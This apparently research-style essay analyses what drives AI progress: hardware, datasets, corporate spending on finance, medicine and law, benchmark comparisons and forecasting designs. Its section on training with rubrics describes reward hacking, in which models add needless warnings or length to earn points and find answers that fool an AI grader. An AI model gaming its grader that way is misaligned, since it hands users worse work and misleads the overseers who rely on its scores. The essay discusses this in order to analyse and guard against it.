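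The method alone wasn't enough either, since researchers had been training similar networks since 1989. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) blames much of the delay on hardware. Training a neural network largely means multiplying big tables of numbers. An ordinary processor mostly works through instructions one after another and has to keep fetching numbers from memory, while a graphics processor does many of the multiplications at once. Hooker gives the example of a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

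Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available machines, even if another idea is better. Demand for video games made graphics processors cheap, which made it possible to train an AI skill for a different market. This effect is now less accidental, because a new chip costs $30–80 million to develop and manufacturers therefore design for methods that already have customers. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on specialised chips.

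Hooker concedes that nobody can easily tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can influence hardware by writing software for upcoming machines, which creates a market for them. These are fair objections to the idea that hardware determines which research succeeds, but they don't undermine the example of graphics processors, because the difference in speed was so large.

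Others put more weight on datasets. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross lists six famous advances and counts the years since the publication of the main algorithm and the release of the main dataset:

| Advance | Years after algorithm | Years after dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Chess (Deep Blue), 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
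| Jeopardy! (Watson), 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Image recognition (GoogLeNet), 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| Atari games (DeepMind), 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18 | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross suggests that a lack of datasets held AI back, but the sample is six hand-picked successes and leaves out datasets that led nowhere. The dates also depend on which version is counted. GoogLeNet's algorithm is dated to 1989 in this table, although the 2014 version contained many later improvements, while Watson's dataset counts as one year old because it is dated by its last update. Dating both algorithms and datasets by their latest version would close most of the gap between them. People may also build a dataset because they can see that success is near, so a short wait between the two doesn't show that the dataset caused the success.

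Most likely, all three ingredients were necessary for image recognition, and the dataset arrived last. As with budgets and trainability in the earlier model, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. If training without graphics processors had been 30 times slower, each attempt would have taken about six months, and the Toronto team could hardly have experimented. Without ImageNet, neural networks would probably still have advanced, since they had already won smaller contests in 2011, but fewer people would have noticed. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls a lot of stigma around deep learning and thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept it without such benchmarks. On this view, ImageNet also redirected investment, because sceptics couldn't dismiss the result.

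### Who makes the datasets and what companies study

If the sponsors of datasets influence what others work on, the number of sponsors matters. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links papers to the datasets they use. The paper used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated dataset use was. The coefficient is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they use only one. For example, if seven papers use one dataset and three other datasets appear in one paper each, the coefficient, corrected for the small sample, is 0.6. The median across research tasks in 2020 was also 0.6, after concentration had risen for several years.

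Twelve institutions introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses in the sample. Four of the eight leading face recognition datasets had no funders other than companies, the American military or the Chinese government. Koch and colleagues suspect that such institutions influence the research agenda, but say that proving it is beyond the scope of their study. A large dataset may also become popular because it is good, and rich institutions can best afford to make one.

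In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) used software to sort AI papers posted online up to August 2020 by topic. The variety of topics grew strongly after 2012 and stopped growing around 2017. Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range than the rest, concentrating on areas such as advertising, product recommendations and graphics processors. Academics did relatively more work on health and ethics.

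The demand account predicts this, but the link to companies is weaker than it looks. When Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations and adjusted for how much each published, companies covered a clearly narrower range of topics in only 5 of 18 versions of the analysis. Some of the narrowest organisations were elite universities, including MIT and Stanford. Published papers are also a poor guide to what companies spend money on. The study classes autonomous driving as an academic speciality, although companies were spending billions on it and evidently publishing little of what they learned.

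Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, found a similar turning point in 7.2 million computer science papers. The concentration of keywords, measured by the Gini coefficient, hardly changed from 1990 until 2017, when researchers introduced the design behind today's language models. It then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. More than half of the researchers who changed subfield moved into AI. Lu and colleagues warn that such crowding uses up the variety of ideas that the next breakthrough needs. However, they measured words in papers rather than AI's capabilities, which improved very quickly while the vocabulary narrowed.

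Shared tests may have contributed to this narrowing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises Koch and Peterson's argument that tests of accuracy give researchers little reason to try anything other than deep learning, which suits these tests because it improves reliably with more data and computing. So a funder who rewards high scores may speed up work on one skill and also favour one method of achieving it.

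### Well-funded programmes that failed

From 1971 to 1976, DARPA funded a speech recognition programme with a numerical target, as KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program* describes. Systems had to handle about 1,000 words in a quiet room and misunderstand fewer than 10% of requests. One system, Harpy, met the target, but DARPA didn't fund a continuation. The teams had no shared test and worked on different tasks, so their results were hard to compare. Harpy's restricted grammar left about 33 possible words at each point in a sentence, while a rival that missed the target had to choose from nearly 200.

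Japan's Fifth Generation project is the best-known failure. From 1982 to 1992, the Japanese government spent more than $400 million on computers that would reason by logic and eventually understand ordinary language. The engineers built working machines with hundreds of processors, but hardly anyone wanted them. Hooker lists the project among several that favoured logic programming and were poorly suited to neural networks. The list also includes the Connection Machine, whose American maker went bankrupt after its DARPA funding ran out. Ordinary processors were also improving so quickly that specialised machines soon lost their advantage.

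Funding and a numerical target were not enough on their own. The Fifth Generation engineers measured their computers' speed in logical inferences per second, which is as easy to check as a word error rate. But a low word error rate means accurate transcription, which is useful in itself, while a machine could make millions of inferences per second and still not understand a sentence.

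## Finance, law and medicine since 2025: what happened when the companies turned to them

Finance, law and medicine offer a more recent test of what spending achieves. Work in these fields is valuable, and much of it is harder to check than code. From mid-2025, AI companies built products for the three professions and hired specialists to write training material. If investment drives progress, the models should then have improved faster at this work than before, and narrowed the gap with their performance in coding. The test is imperfect because the companies chose when to turn to each field, and probably did so once the models were good enough to sell.

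### When the turn came

Finance came first, with *Claude for Financial Services* (2025), in which Anthropic announced a product for banks and investors on July 15. The product connected Anthropic's existing models to data from companies such as FactSet, PitchBook and S&P Global, and included help with installation. The launch shows that Anthropic wanted to sell to financial firms, but the announcement mentions no new training. Some demand predated the launch, as the hedge fund Bridgewater had been building tools with Claude since 2023.

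Clearer evidence of training comes from that October. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload*, reported that more than 100 former investment bankers were working on an OpenAI project called Mercury. Each was expected to build one financial model a week in Excel, for example of a company's restructuring, and to write the accompanying instructions. A reviewer sent back corrections before the work went into OpenAI's systems. At that pace, 100 people would produce about 5,200 financial models a year, roughly a fifth of the number of coding tasks that DeepSeek took from GitHub to train V3.2.

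By May 2026 Anthropic had added ten finance agents for jobs such as reviewing audits and building pitchbooks (the presentations bankers use to win clients). OpenAI had released finance tools alongside GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *Anthropic deepens its ties to Wall Street* (2026).

Both companies launched healthcare products in January 2026, but the work began earlier. OpenAI published HealthBench, its test of health conversations, in May 2025. Physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers by June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). At ten minutes each, those reviews would take one physician nearly 60 years of full-time work. OpenAI describes the resulting rubrics mainly as a way to measure answers, so it is unclear how much it also trains on them.

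It is hardest to say when the AI companies turned to law. Much of the legal software comes from companies such as Harvey, which build on the AI companies' models. Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026, added a legal plug-in within weeks, and began merging Cowork with its chat service in September. Anthropic states in its prospectus, quoted by Rijo, that people adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same point. But Cowork serves every kind of office work, so its growth isn't evidence about law in particular.

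Specialists in all three fields were already writing training tasks when these products appeared. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel described doctors, lawyers and finance professionals who wrote tasks, solutions and rubrics for AI companies, on contracts that typically lasted at least three months.

### Training without an answer key

The simplest method is imitation. The AI learns to reproduce the steps in an example, such as a banker's finished Excel model, without anyone having to score its work. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees considered this more practical than reinforcement learning when good examples are easy to get but a reliable grader is not. However, an AI trained this way doesn't find out which of its own mistakes matter.

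Reinforcement learning requires a score, and a rubric can supply one. For example, a sample question in Vals AI's finance test, *Finance Agent v1.1*, asks how much Netflix's share repurchases changed between the last quarters of 2023 and 2024. The expert who wrote the answer added up the monthly purchases listed in two annual reports, got 5,477,608 shares for the 2023 quarter and 1,165,827 for the 2024 quarter, and calculated a fall of 79%. A rubric can check for each of these three numbers separately, using a second AI model to look for them in the first model's answer.

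Some mistakes matter more than others, so the next version of the test, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, gives the checks different weights and marks some as dealbreakers. Suppose the percentage is a dealbreaker with weight 3, and each of the two share counts has weight 1. An answer with the right percentage but one missing count gets 4 points out of 5, or 80%. If the percentage is wrong, the answer gets nothing, even if both counts are right. Vals AI uses this scoring for tests, but a developer can also use it as a reward in training.

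In *Finance Agent Benchmark*, Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu (2025) spared experts from writing every grading criterion by having GPT-4o draft rubrics from the experts' answers. They reviewed each rubric by hand and added a check for contradictions, so an answer loses credit if any part of it conflicts with the expert's.

Without such safeguards, a model can earn points for bad work. Suppose a medical rubric gives one point for each warning that a physician considered necessary and deducts nothing for unnecessary ones. A warning that is needed in one case out of five adds 0.2 points on average, so the model learns to include it every time. A penalty of 0.25 points for each unnecessary warning would remove the incentive:

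0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0

Longer answers have more chances to meet a rubric's criteria, which is probably why OpenAI adjusts scores for length on HealthBench Professional, a harder version of its HealthBench test.

A model can also learn what its grader rewards. GPT-4.1 graded the original HealthBench, and its judgements agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. That is good enough for many tests, but training demands more of a grader, because over thousands of attempts a model may find answers that score well but wouldn't convince a physician. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to this kind of cheating as the most important quality of a training task, and one said it took "many many iterations" to achieve.

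### Finance before and after

The first version of Vals AI's finance test had 537 questions in nine categories, from looking up a company's revenue to working out how much it could spend on acquisitions. Models could search the web and a database of company filings. An expert took 16.8 minutes per question on average, at a cost of $25.66. OpenAI's o3 took 3.1 minutes and cost $3.79. It had the best score in spring 2025, but got only 46.8% of the questions right. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o got 20%.

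By May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 led Vals AI's test with 64.4%. That score isn't strictly comparable with earlier ones because Vals AI had revised the test a few months before. Finance experts had checked the questions, exact dates had replaced phrases such as "last three quarters", and the search tool and grader were new.

To estimate the effect of the turn to finance, a researcher can compare the change in its rate of progress with the change in another field:

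effect = (finance rate after − finance rate before) − (coding rate after − coding rate before)

This removes anything that speeds up or slows down both fields equally, such as better general models. For coding, SWE-bench Verified covers nearly the same months. OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o in August 2024 and 69.1% for o3 in April 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% that November. The rates below are monthly increases in the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

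| Field | Before, August 2024 to April 2025 | After April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.157 | 0.060 (to April 2026) | −0.097 |
| Coding | 0.188 | 0.091 (to November 2025) | −0.097 |

Progress in finance slowed after companies turned to it, but coding slowed by the same amount, so the estimated effect is zero. The exact match is luck, because random error in the finance scores alone could move the estimate by about 0.05 in either direction, nearly as much as finance's whole rate of progress in the later period (0.060). If companies had doubled their investment in finance and β were 0.5, the rate would have risen by about 41%, which would account for less than 0.02 of that 0.060. This comparison is too imprecise to detect an effect of that size.

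The comparison also has several biases. Companies were spending more on coding at the same time, so the result is at best the effect of the extra money for finance relative to the extra money for coding. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified probably exaggerate coding's slowdown, which makes finance look better. The revisions to the finance test may have helped finance too. On the other hand, the later period starts three months before Anthropic's product and six months before the report on Mercury, so part of it probably came too early for the new investment to have an effect.

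Some of finance's progress may also have come from investment in coding. Bridgewater's first Claude-based assistant for analysts worked partly by writing Python code, and a model that programs well can also build a spreadsheet. The formula can't separate the effect of that investment from the effect of hiring bankers.

### Two OpenAI models on six tests

Comparing successive models from one company avoids some of these problems. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra received "targeted training for professional environments". The table compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Vals AI ran the finance test, and the other scores are OpenAI's own.

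| Test | Field | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 8.3 |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% | 3.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 37.3% | 57.9% | 2.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | Medicine | 60.5% | 63.4% | 1.1 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Coding | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.1 |
| Finance Agent v2 | Finance | 53.8% | 53.5% | 1.0 |

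The training for professional work seems to have helped with workflows across business software but not with analysing company accounts. This fits the verifiability explanation fairly well, because it is usually easier to check whether a model updated the right customer record than whether it valued a company sensibly. But the results on the two coding tests differ by almost as much as the results on coding and finance do, so the findings depend heavily on which tests are used.

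OpenAI's scores also deserve some caution. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the company revised some of them after the launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that the technical documentation doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

Astra may have done no better in finance partly because it worked less on each question. It used about 20% fewer tokens than Sol on the finance test and finished in 12 minutes instead of 19. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar pattern on its version of GDPval, where Astra took 24 turns per task to Sol's 45 and scored about 45 rating points lower. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means graders would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra tied for first in coding in the same results. Artificial Analysis gives no separate figures for lawyers,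 nurses or financial analysts, so the gap may not hold for their work.

### Whether investment helped finance

Two versions of one model provide the best evidence that targeted work can raise finance scores. Ling 3.0 Flash, from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, scores 30.3% on Finance Agent v2. Ling 3.0 Flash Fin, which, judging by its name, is a version for finance, scores 54.9% at about the same cost per question. If the two share the same base model, general progress can't explain the gap.

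The gain may partly reflect preparation for this particular test. Vals AI keeps 450 questions secret for scoring but offers another 450 for license, with the same mix of topics and difficulty, and a developer could train on those or on imitations of them. The leaderboard doesn't show whether Ant Group did so. Ling 3.0 Flash also started with a low score, and training may improve an already strong model less.

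The leading companies' public efforts don't predict whose models are ahead. In May 2026 Axios called Anthropic the dominant AI provider on Wall Street and noted that its models did best on Vals AI's finance tests. By the end of October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4%, while Claude Opus 5.5 had 58.6%. Google has also improved more this year. Its February model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores 43.0%. Converted to odds, the score of Google's best model rose 2.5-fold, compared with 1.3-fold from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5. Product launches are a poor measure of investment in capability, since Google may have invested in finance without announcing it, or its general models may have improved more.

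Vals AI has its own commercial interests. Anthropic used Vals AI's results to promote the 2025 finance product, and AfterQuery, which sells expert training data, checked the questions for the revised test. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invested in Vals AI in August 2026. The firm's partners Li, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Investing in Vals* that developers optimise models for public tests. These interests don't make the scores wrong, and Vals AI reduces the risk of favouritism by using graders from three different AI companies.

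Finance hasn't caught up with coding. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 60% of the questions on the revised 2026 test. If METR's formula for software also applies to finance, a slope of 0.6 and the experts' average of 16.8 minutes give a time horizon of about 27 minutes. Cotra reported a horizon of about 12 hours for the same model on software tasks, roughly 27 times as long. Faulty questions could lower the finance score, but even if a tenth of the test's questions had no correct answer, the horizon would be only about 38 minutes.

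The gap has probably grown. The same calculation gives o3 a horizon of about 15 minutes in finance, while METR's estimates for software and similar fields started at around 50 minutes. These figures are rough because the questions are short and the horizon depends heavily on the assumed slope.

Building financial models, the skill that OpenAI hired bankers to teach, is still the weakest category on Finance Agent v2, where no AI model scores above 34.5%. It may not be the category that improved least, but Vals AI hasn't published its past scores. The test's designers also required every question to have a single correct answer, so it covers the parts of finance that are easier to check. AI's judgement about which company to buy may have improved faster or slower than these scores suggest.

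### Medicine

OpenAI's models improved quickly at health questions before the company had any healthcare product. In results OpenAI published with its open models, GPT-4o scored 32.0 on HealthBench, o1 scored 41.8 and o3 scored 59.8. On the test's hardest questions, the same models scored 0, 7.9 and 31.6.

From GPT-4o to o3, the odds rose by a factor of about 3.2 on HealthBench and 3.5 on the finance test. The comparison is loose because a HealthBench score is a share of rubric points, not a success rate. But similar gains in two unrelated fields suggest a common cause, most likely the reasoning training that OpenAI introduced with o1. Work with physicians may have contributed, since it must have begun before HealthBench came out.

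In tests with models from September 2024, physicians could improve the AI's answers by editing them. By April 2025, answers from o3 and GPT-4.1 were scoring higher on HealthBench than physicians' own, according to The Decoder. The healthcare products of January 2026 therefore came at least eight months after good results.

A later product does show that investment can raise scores without a new model. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, which put GPT-5.4 in a workspace for medical professionals, scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional. The ordinary GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports. By September, the general GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken the clinicians' product with a score of 60.5.

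Anthropic's models made similar progress on the same test. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and OpenAI later measured 56.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 60.9 for Claude Fable 5. If OpenAI's physicians were the main cause of the gains, its own models should have pulled further ahead. But Anthropic may also have hired physicians, so this is only moderate evidence that the gains came from general progress. The scoring procedure may also have changed between the two rounds.

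HealthBench Professional is a demanding test. About a third of its examples come from physicians who looked for weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. But OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, as Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* points out. OpenAI also uses GPT-5.4 to grade both its own and its rivals' models, which could favour answers in the style OpenAI trains for.

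OpenAI's strongest claim, based on real conversations, is that the share of health answers flagged by an automatic monitor for a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months of spring 2026. Physicians also rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, which reached users in May, higher than answers from older models or other physicians. OpenAI gives no comparable error rate for subjects its physicians didn't work on, such as cooking or car repair. If errors there also fell by 71%, general improvement in the model would be enough to explain the drop in health errors.

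Investment in health has probably helped somewhat, but there is no good evidence that it sped up progress beyond what general improvements would have brought. Whether medicine caught up with coding depends on the kind of medical work. In written advice, models outscored physicians on OpenAI's test as early as April 2025, when coding models still failed nearly a third of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. But written answers test little of the work of treating patients, which involves examining them, following them over time and acting on incomplete records.

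### Law

There is less evidence about law than about finance or medicine. The nearest test with public results is Vals AI's *CorpFin*, which asks about long credit agreements (contracts for business loans) and so tests reading more than drafting. Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 73.2%, when Vals AI retired the test in August 2026 because results had levelled off. The next two models were within two points of it. Scores may have levelled off there because some questions have disputed answers, which would be unsurprising for contracts.

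The main evidence for recent progress in legal work is praise from customers. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Harvey's head of applied research calls the model "a significant quality improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. He says it identifies unsupported assumptions and turns gaps into specific drafting proposals. Harvey tests models on legal work every day, so his opinion deserves some weight. But Harvey sells software built on such models, OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in it, and the announcement includes no scores.

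Mercor's APEX also covers law, but it can't show a change in the rate of progress because Mercor published it in 2025, after AI companies had begun turning to the professions. Mercor also sells legal rubrics to AI companies. A model trained on them may score higher on APEX because it has learned what Mercor's lawyers look for, even if Mercor keeps the test questions out of the training data. Lawyers who have never worked for a data supplier could measure this effect by grading the same answers without seeing Mercor's rubrics.

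AI companies and their suppliers have clearly invested more in law since 2025, and models have probably improved at it. Whether the investment sped up that improvement is unknown, as is the size of the gap between the models' abilities in law and coding. Finding out would require a blind comparison of old and new models on the same real drafting assignments.

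## What a change in spending would predict

When AI companies hired bankers, physicians and lawyers, they didn't state in advance how much faster their models should improve. Without such a forecast, people can fit almost any later result, including the unclear results so far, to the claim that demand drives which capabilities advance. A forecast that could fail has to name a field, a measured change in spending, a test fixed in advance, the size of the expected improvement and how long it should take to appear.

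### A worked example for office workflows

Suppose that in January 2027 a company triples its spending on training models for office workflows, such as filing expense reports, and keeps it at that level. Assume that β, the response of progress to investment, is 0.5. Assume also a delay of nine months while suppliers write tasks and the company trains and releases a model. From October 2027, the yearly rate of progress should then rise by a factor of:

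3^0.5 ≈ 1.7

Before the money is spent, an outside group chooses 1,000 office assignments, keeps them secret and sets a budget for each attempt. It then tests the company's best model from each of three Octobers. If the odds of acceptable work tripled in the year before the effect, the forecast looks like this:

| Model from | If the extra money does nothing | If the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
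| October 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| October 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| October 2028 | 50% | 69% |

A score of 69% wouldn't be enough to confirm the forecast, because AI progress may speed up in every field. If METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration also holds for office work, progress on that work could speed up 1.7 times without extra spending. The group therefore also has to test a field where spending hardly changed. If progress in that field speeds up 1.3 times, progress on office workflows should speed up about 2.3 times.

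Dividing the office speed-up by the other field's gives the relative speed-up, and from it an estimate of β:

β = log(relative speed-up) / log 3

A relative speed-up of 1.3 would put β at about 0.24, so the forecast would fail but spending would still matter. A result close to 1 would count against the demand account itself, because tripling the budget would have had almost no effect. The test has to be large enough to tell these results apart. With 1,000 assignments in each field, the expected extra gain is roughly three times the random error, but with 100 it is smaller than the error. The forecaster should also name a final date, such as October 2029, or a defender can always reply that the money needs more time.

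If a new grading method prompted a company to spend more on a capability, either the method or the money could explain faster progress. Sorting tasks in advance by how easy they are to check would help separate the two explanations. Updating a customer record is easy to check, while recommending a supplier is not. If the company triples spending on both and progress speeds up only on the first, ease of checking matters more than the money.

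The demand account holds that customers' payments raise investment and that investment raises capability. The example also tests only the second claim. If revenue from office products tripled and training budgets stayed flat, the first claim would fail whatever the value of β.

Measuring the change in spending is the hardest part. Suppliers' valuations are one possible sign. AfterQuery, which sells training data, was valued at $300 million in April 2026 and reportedly $3.2 billion in September, according to TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*. But a valuation reflects hopes about future sales, and AfterQuery's covers every field it serves. A developer could provide a much better measure by publishing how many office tasks it used to train each model and what they cost.

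The fixed budget per attempt matters too, because companies may spend money on making models cheaper instead of more capable, and a test of quality alone would not measure that improvement. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that economics will drive Anthropic's innovation more than new functions, and notes that some organisations have already pulled back from Claude Code.

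### Where demand was growing in late 2026

Some recent shifts in spending could provide such a test. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that business spending on AI reached $177 billion by September 2026, up from $33 billion a year earlier. Of this, $77.3 billion went to applications, including $34.0 billion for coding and $25.0 billion for chatbots, the closest category to general office work. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits if AI spending appears to be growing rapidly.

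The companies are competing for office customers. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, list new agents built into Google's Workspace office software in October. In November, they reported that Anthropic had launched applications that compete with Google's and Microsoft's. Commercial demand has risen, but Menlo Ventures thinks spending concentrates on coding and chatbots partly because agents' results there can be verified. Ease of checking may therefore explain some of the demand.

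Growth in office work could also stall. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% reported that AI had cut costs by less than 10%. Some businesses are also keeping AI agents out. United Airlines and eBay moved to block them in November, and Barber and Denain report that Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent.

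Security is another field where customers are paying more. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes Anthropic's growth to coding and, more recently, to Mythos, which found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting such flaws, while using about a third as many output tokens. But an attack on a test machine either works or fails, so fast progress in security would fit the verifiability account equally well.

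Demand from governments and armed forces is harder to document. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even the full $800 million, paid in one year, would be less than half a percent of Menlo's total for businesses. Later growth is hard to see in public data. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, for example, has a category for defence and security but leaves out government programmes. A forecast about military skills would also need a public test, which defence buyers have little reason to provide.

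There is just as little evidence on AI companions. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages in the ChatGPT study by Chatterji and colleagues, though that study ended in mid-2025 and didn't cover apps designed as companions. Advertising may give OpenAI a new reason to make ChatGPT a better companion, because people who chat for longer see more adverts. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the company began showing adverts in February 2026 and was on course for $1 billion a year from them by August. That is about 2% of its annualized revenue, probably too little to redirect much training yet.

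### Where only the companies' priorities changed

OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to automate AI development don't depend on a new group of customers. If these plans raise spending on models' research skills and those skills then improve faster, that would show that developer priorities mattered, but not that commercial demand did.

So far, science is more a developer priority than a source of commercial demand. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 at long genomics analyses, and told the White House science office that its models help experts test ideas faster. Anthropic partners with Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories. Drug companies may pay well for such tools, but none of this evidence includes what they spend. A forecaster who finds faster progress in biology should therefore attribute it to investment without assuming whether demand or developer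 priorities motivated that investment.

### How quickly OpenAI moved its processors

Moving computing power can take only days, so it doesn't account for the nine-month delay in the example. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure systems because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease, according to OpenAI.

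These percentages imply that the other models had been using about three times as many processors as Astra-class ones, and that total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI expects the same pattern whenever new controls arrive, because processors remain valuable and researchers find other uses for them. Safety measures can still take up some processors. The company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

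This is good evidence that a company can redirect computing power quickly, but weaker evidence about shifts between fields. The figures cover one week of the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, and the processors moved between models, so researchers may have kept training on the same coding tasks. Customers also played no part in the move. Still, if a company can reassign processors in a week, most of the delay in a forecast must come from hiring experts, building tasks and preparing a release.

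Because processors can be reassigned, a setback in one field can also help another. If businesses stopped buying office agents but continued to buy security tools, a developer could move the office team's processors to security within days. Progress on office agents would then slow and progress on security tools would speed up, even though total investment hadn't changed.

### What a fall in money would do

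Investors and customers could cut their spending separately, and the two leading companies depend on them to different degrees. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so revenue covered just under half of its costs. Anthropic's revenue covered about 97% of its costs. The company attributes its $567 million loss mainly to $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

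Revenue may support less training than it seems to. Menlo Ventures calculates that the AI industry earned $1.70 for every dollar spent on developing models this year, but companies also pay for the computing needed to answer customers' requests. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI kept about 30% of revenue after computing costs while GPT-5 was its main model. At that margin, $1.70 of revenue leaves 51 cents towards each dollar of development, before marketing and most salaries. This calculation applies one company's margin to the whole industry's revenue, and margins may have improved since, but it suggests investors are still paying for a large part of model development.

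Private AI funding has already dropped, from $242 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $102 billion in the third, according to Crunchbase figures collected by AIAIAI.FYI. The drop isn't yet a useful test, because a few huge deals can dominate one quarter, and capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose to about $202 billion in the third. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's count. In November it offered 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

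A real shortage of money would have different effects depending on what drives progress:

| Event | If customer demand matters most | If the companies' own aims matter most | If transfer from general models matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors withdraw, customers stay | Mathematics and household robots slow first | Office work and companions slow first | Fields hardly change unless general training shrinks |
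| Businesses buy less coding help, investors stay | Coding slows first | Coding hardly slows | Coding hardly slows unless general training shrinks |

The second event would be more informative, because customer demand and the companies' own aims have both favoured coding until now. If coding revenue fell by half and coding progress continued at the same speed relative to other fields, revenue could hardly be the main cause of that progress. Any effect would take longer to appear at a company with Anthropic's reserves, which could protect its coding budget for years.

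*OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report published in the Irish Times, describes how OpenAI prioritized ChatGPT over longer-term research and senior researchers left. This may indicate what OpenAI would protect when resources are tight, and it fits the demand account's prediction that companies cut first where revenue is distant. But this is one company's response to competition, and because ChatGPT is a general product, the report doesn't show which skills lost funding.

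The size of any slowdown depends on how much of a field's progress transfers from general training. Suppose a company halves its budget for legal training but keeps improving its general models. With β at 0.5, the progress that comes from legal training falls by 29%. If that training produced 80% of progress in law, total progress falls by about 23%. If it produced only 20%, total progress falls by about 6%, which few tests could detect. Everyday writing and translation would probably change least, since models learned both largely through general training.

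Long contracts complicate these predictions. Anthropic, for example, can't easily cancel most of its computing commitments. If revenue fell, it would probably let its short-term computing contracts expire and then cut whatever else it could, including payments to outside experts. Progress in law and medicine depends on these experts, while progress in mathematics can continue with processors and a proof checker. Legal capabilities might therefore slow before mathematical ones, even though far more customers pay for legal work. A forecaster who ignored the contracts could mistake this for evidence that demand doesn't matter.

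### Skills that few customers will pay for

If investment follows revenue, AI may improve slowly at work that benefits everyone but earns little. Catalini and colleagues make this argument about checking AI's output. A company that uses unchecked work keeps the savings, while other people bear much of the risk, so competition leads companies to check too little. They want governments to treat the tools and reference data for checking as public goods, much like basic research. Their argument rests on an economic model, and they don't measure how much companies now underspend on checking.

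Safety research might suffer less than this suggests, because the companies also need it to release their products. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety, in effect predicting that ability in one kind of research will transfer to another. But it warns that it can't assume safety will keep pace with capability. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow its most advanced work unless the whole industry does, and thinks the filing understates how much the company would sacrifice for safety.

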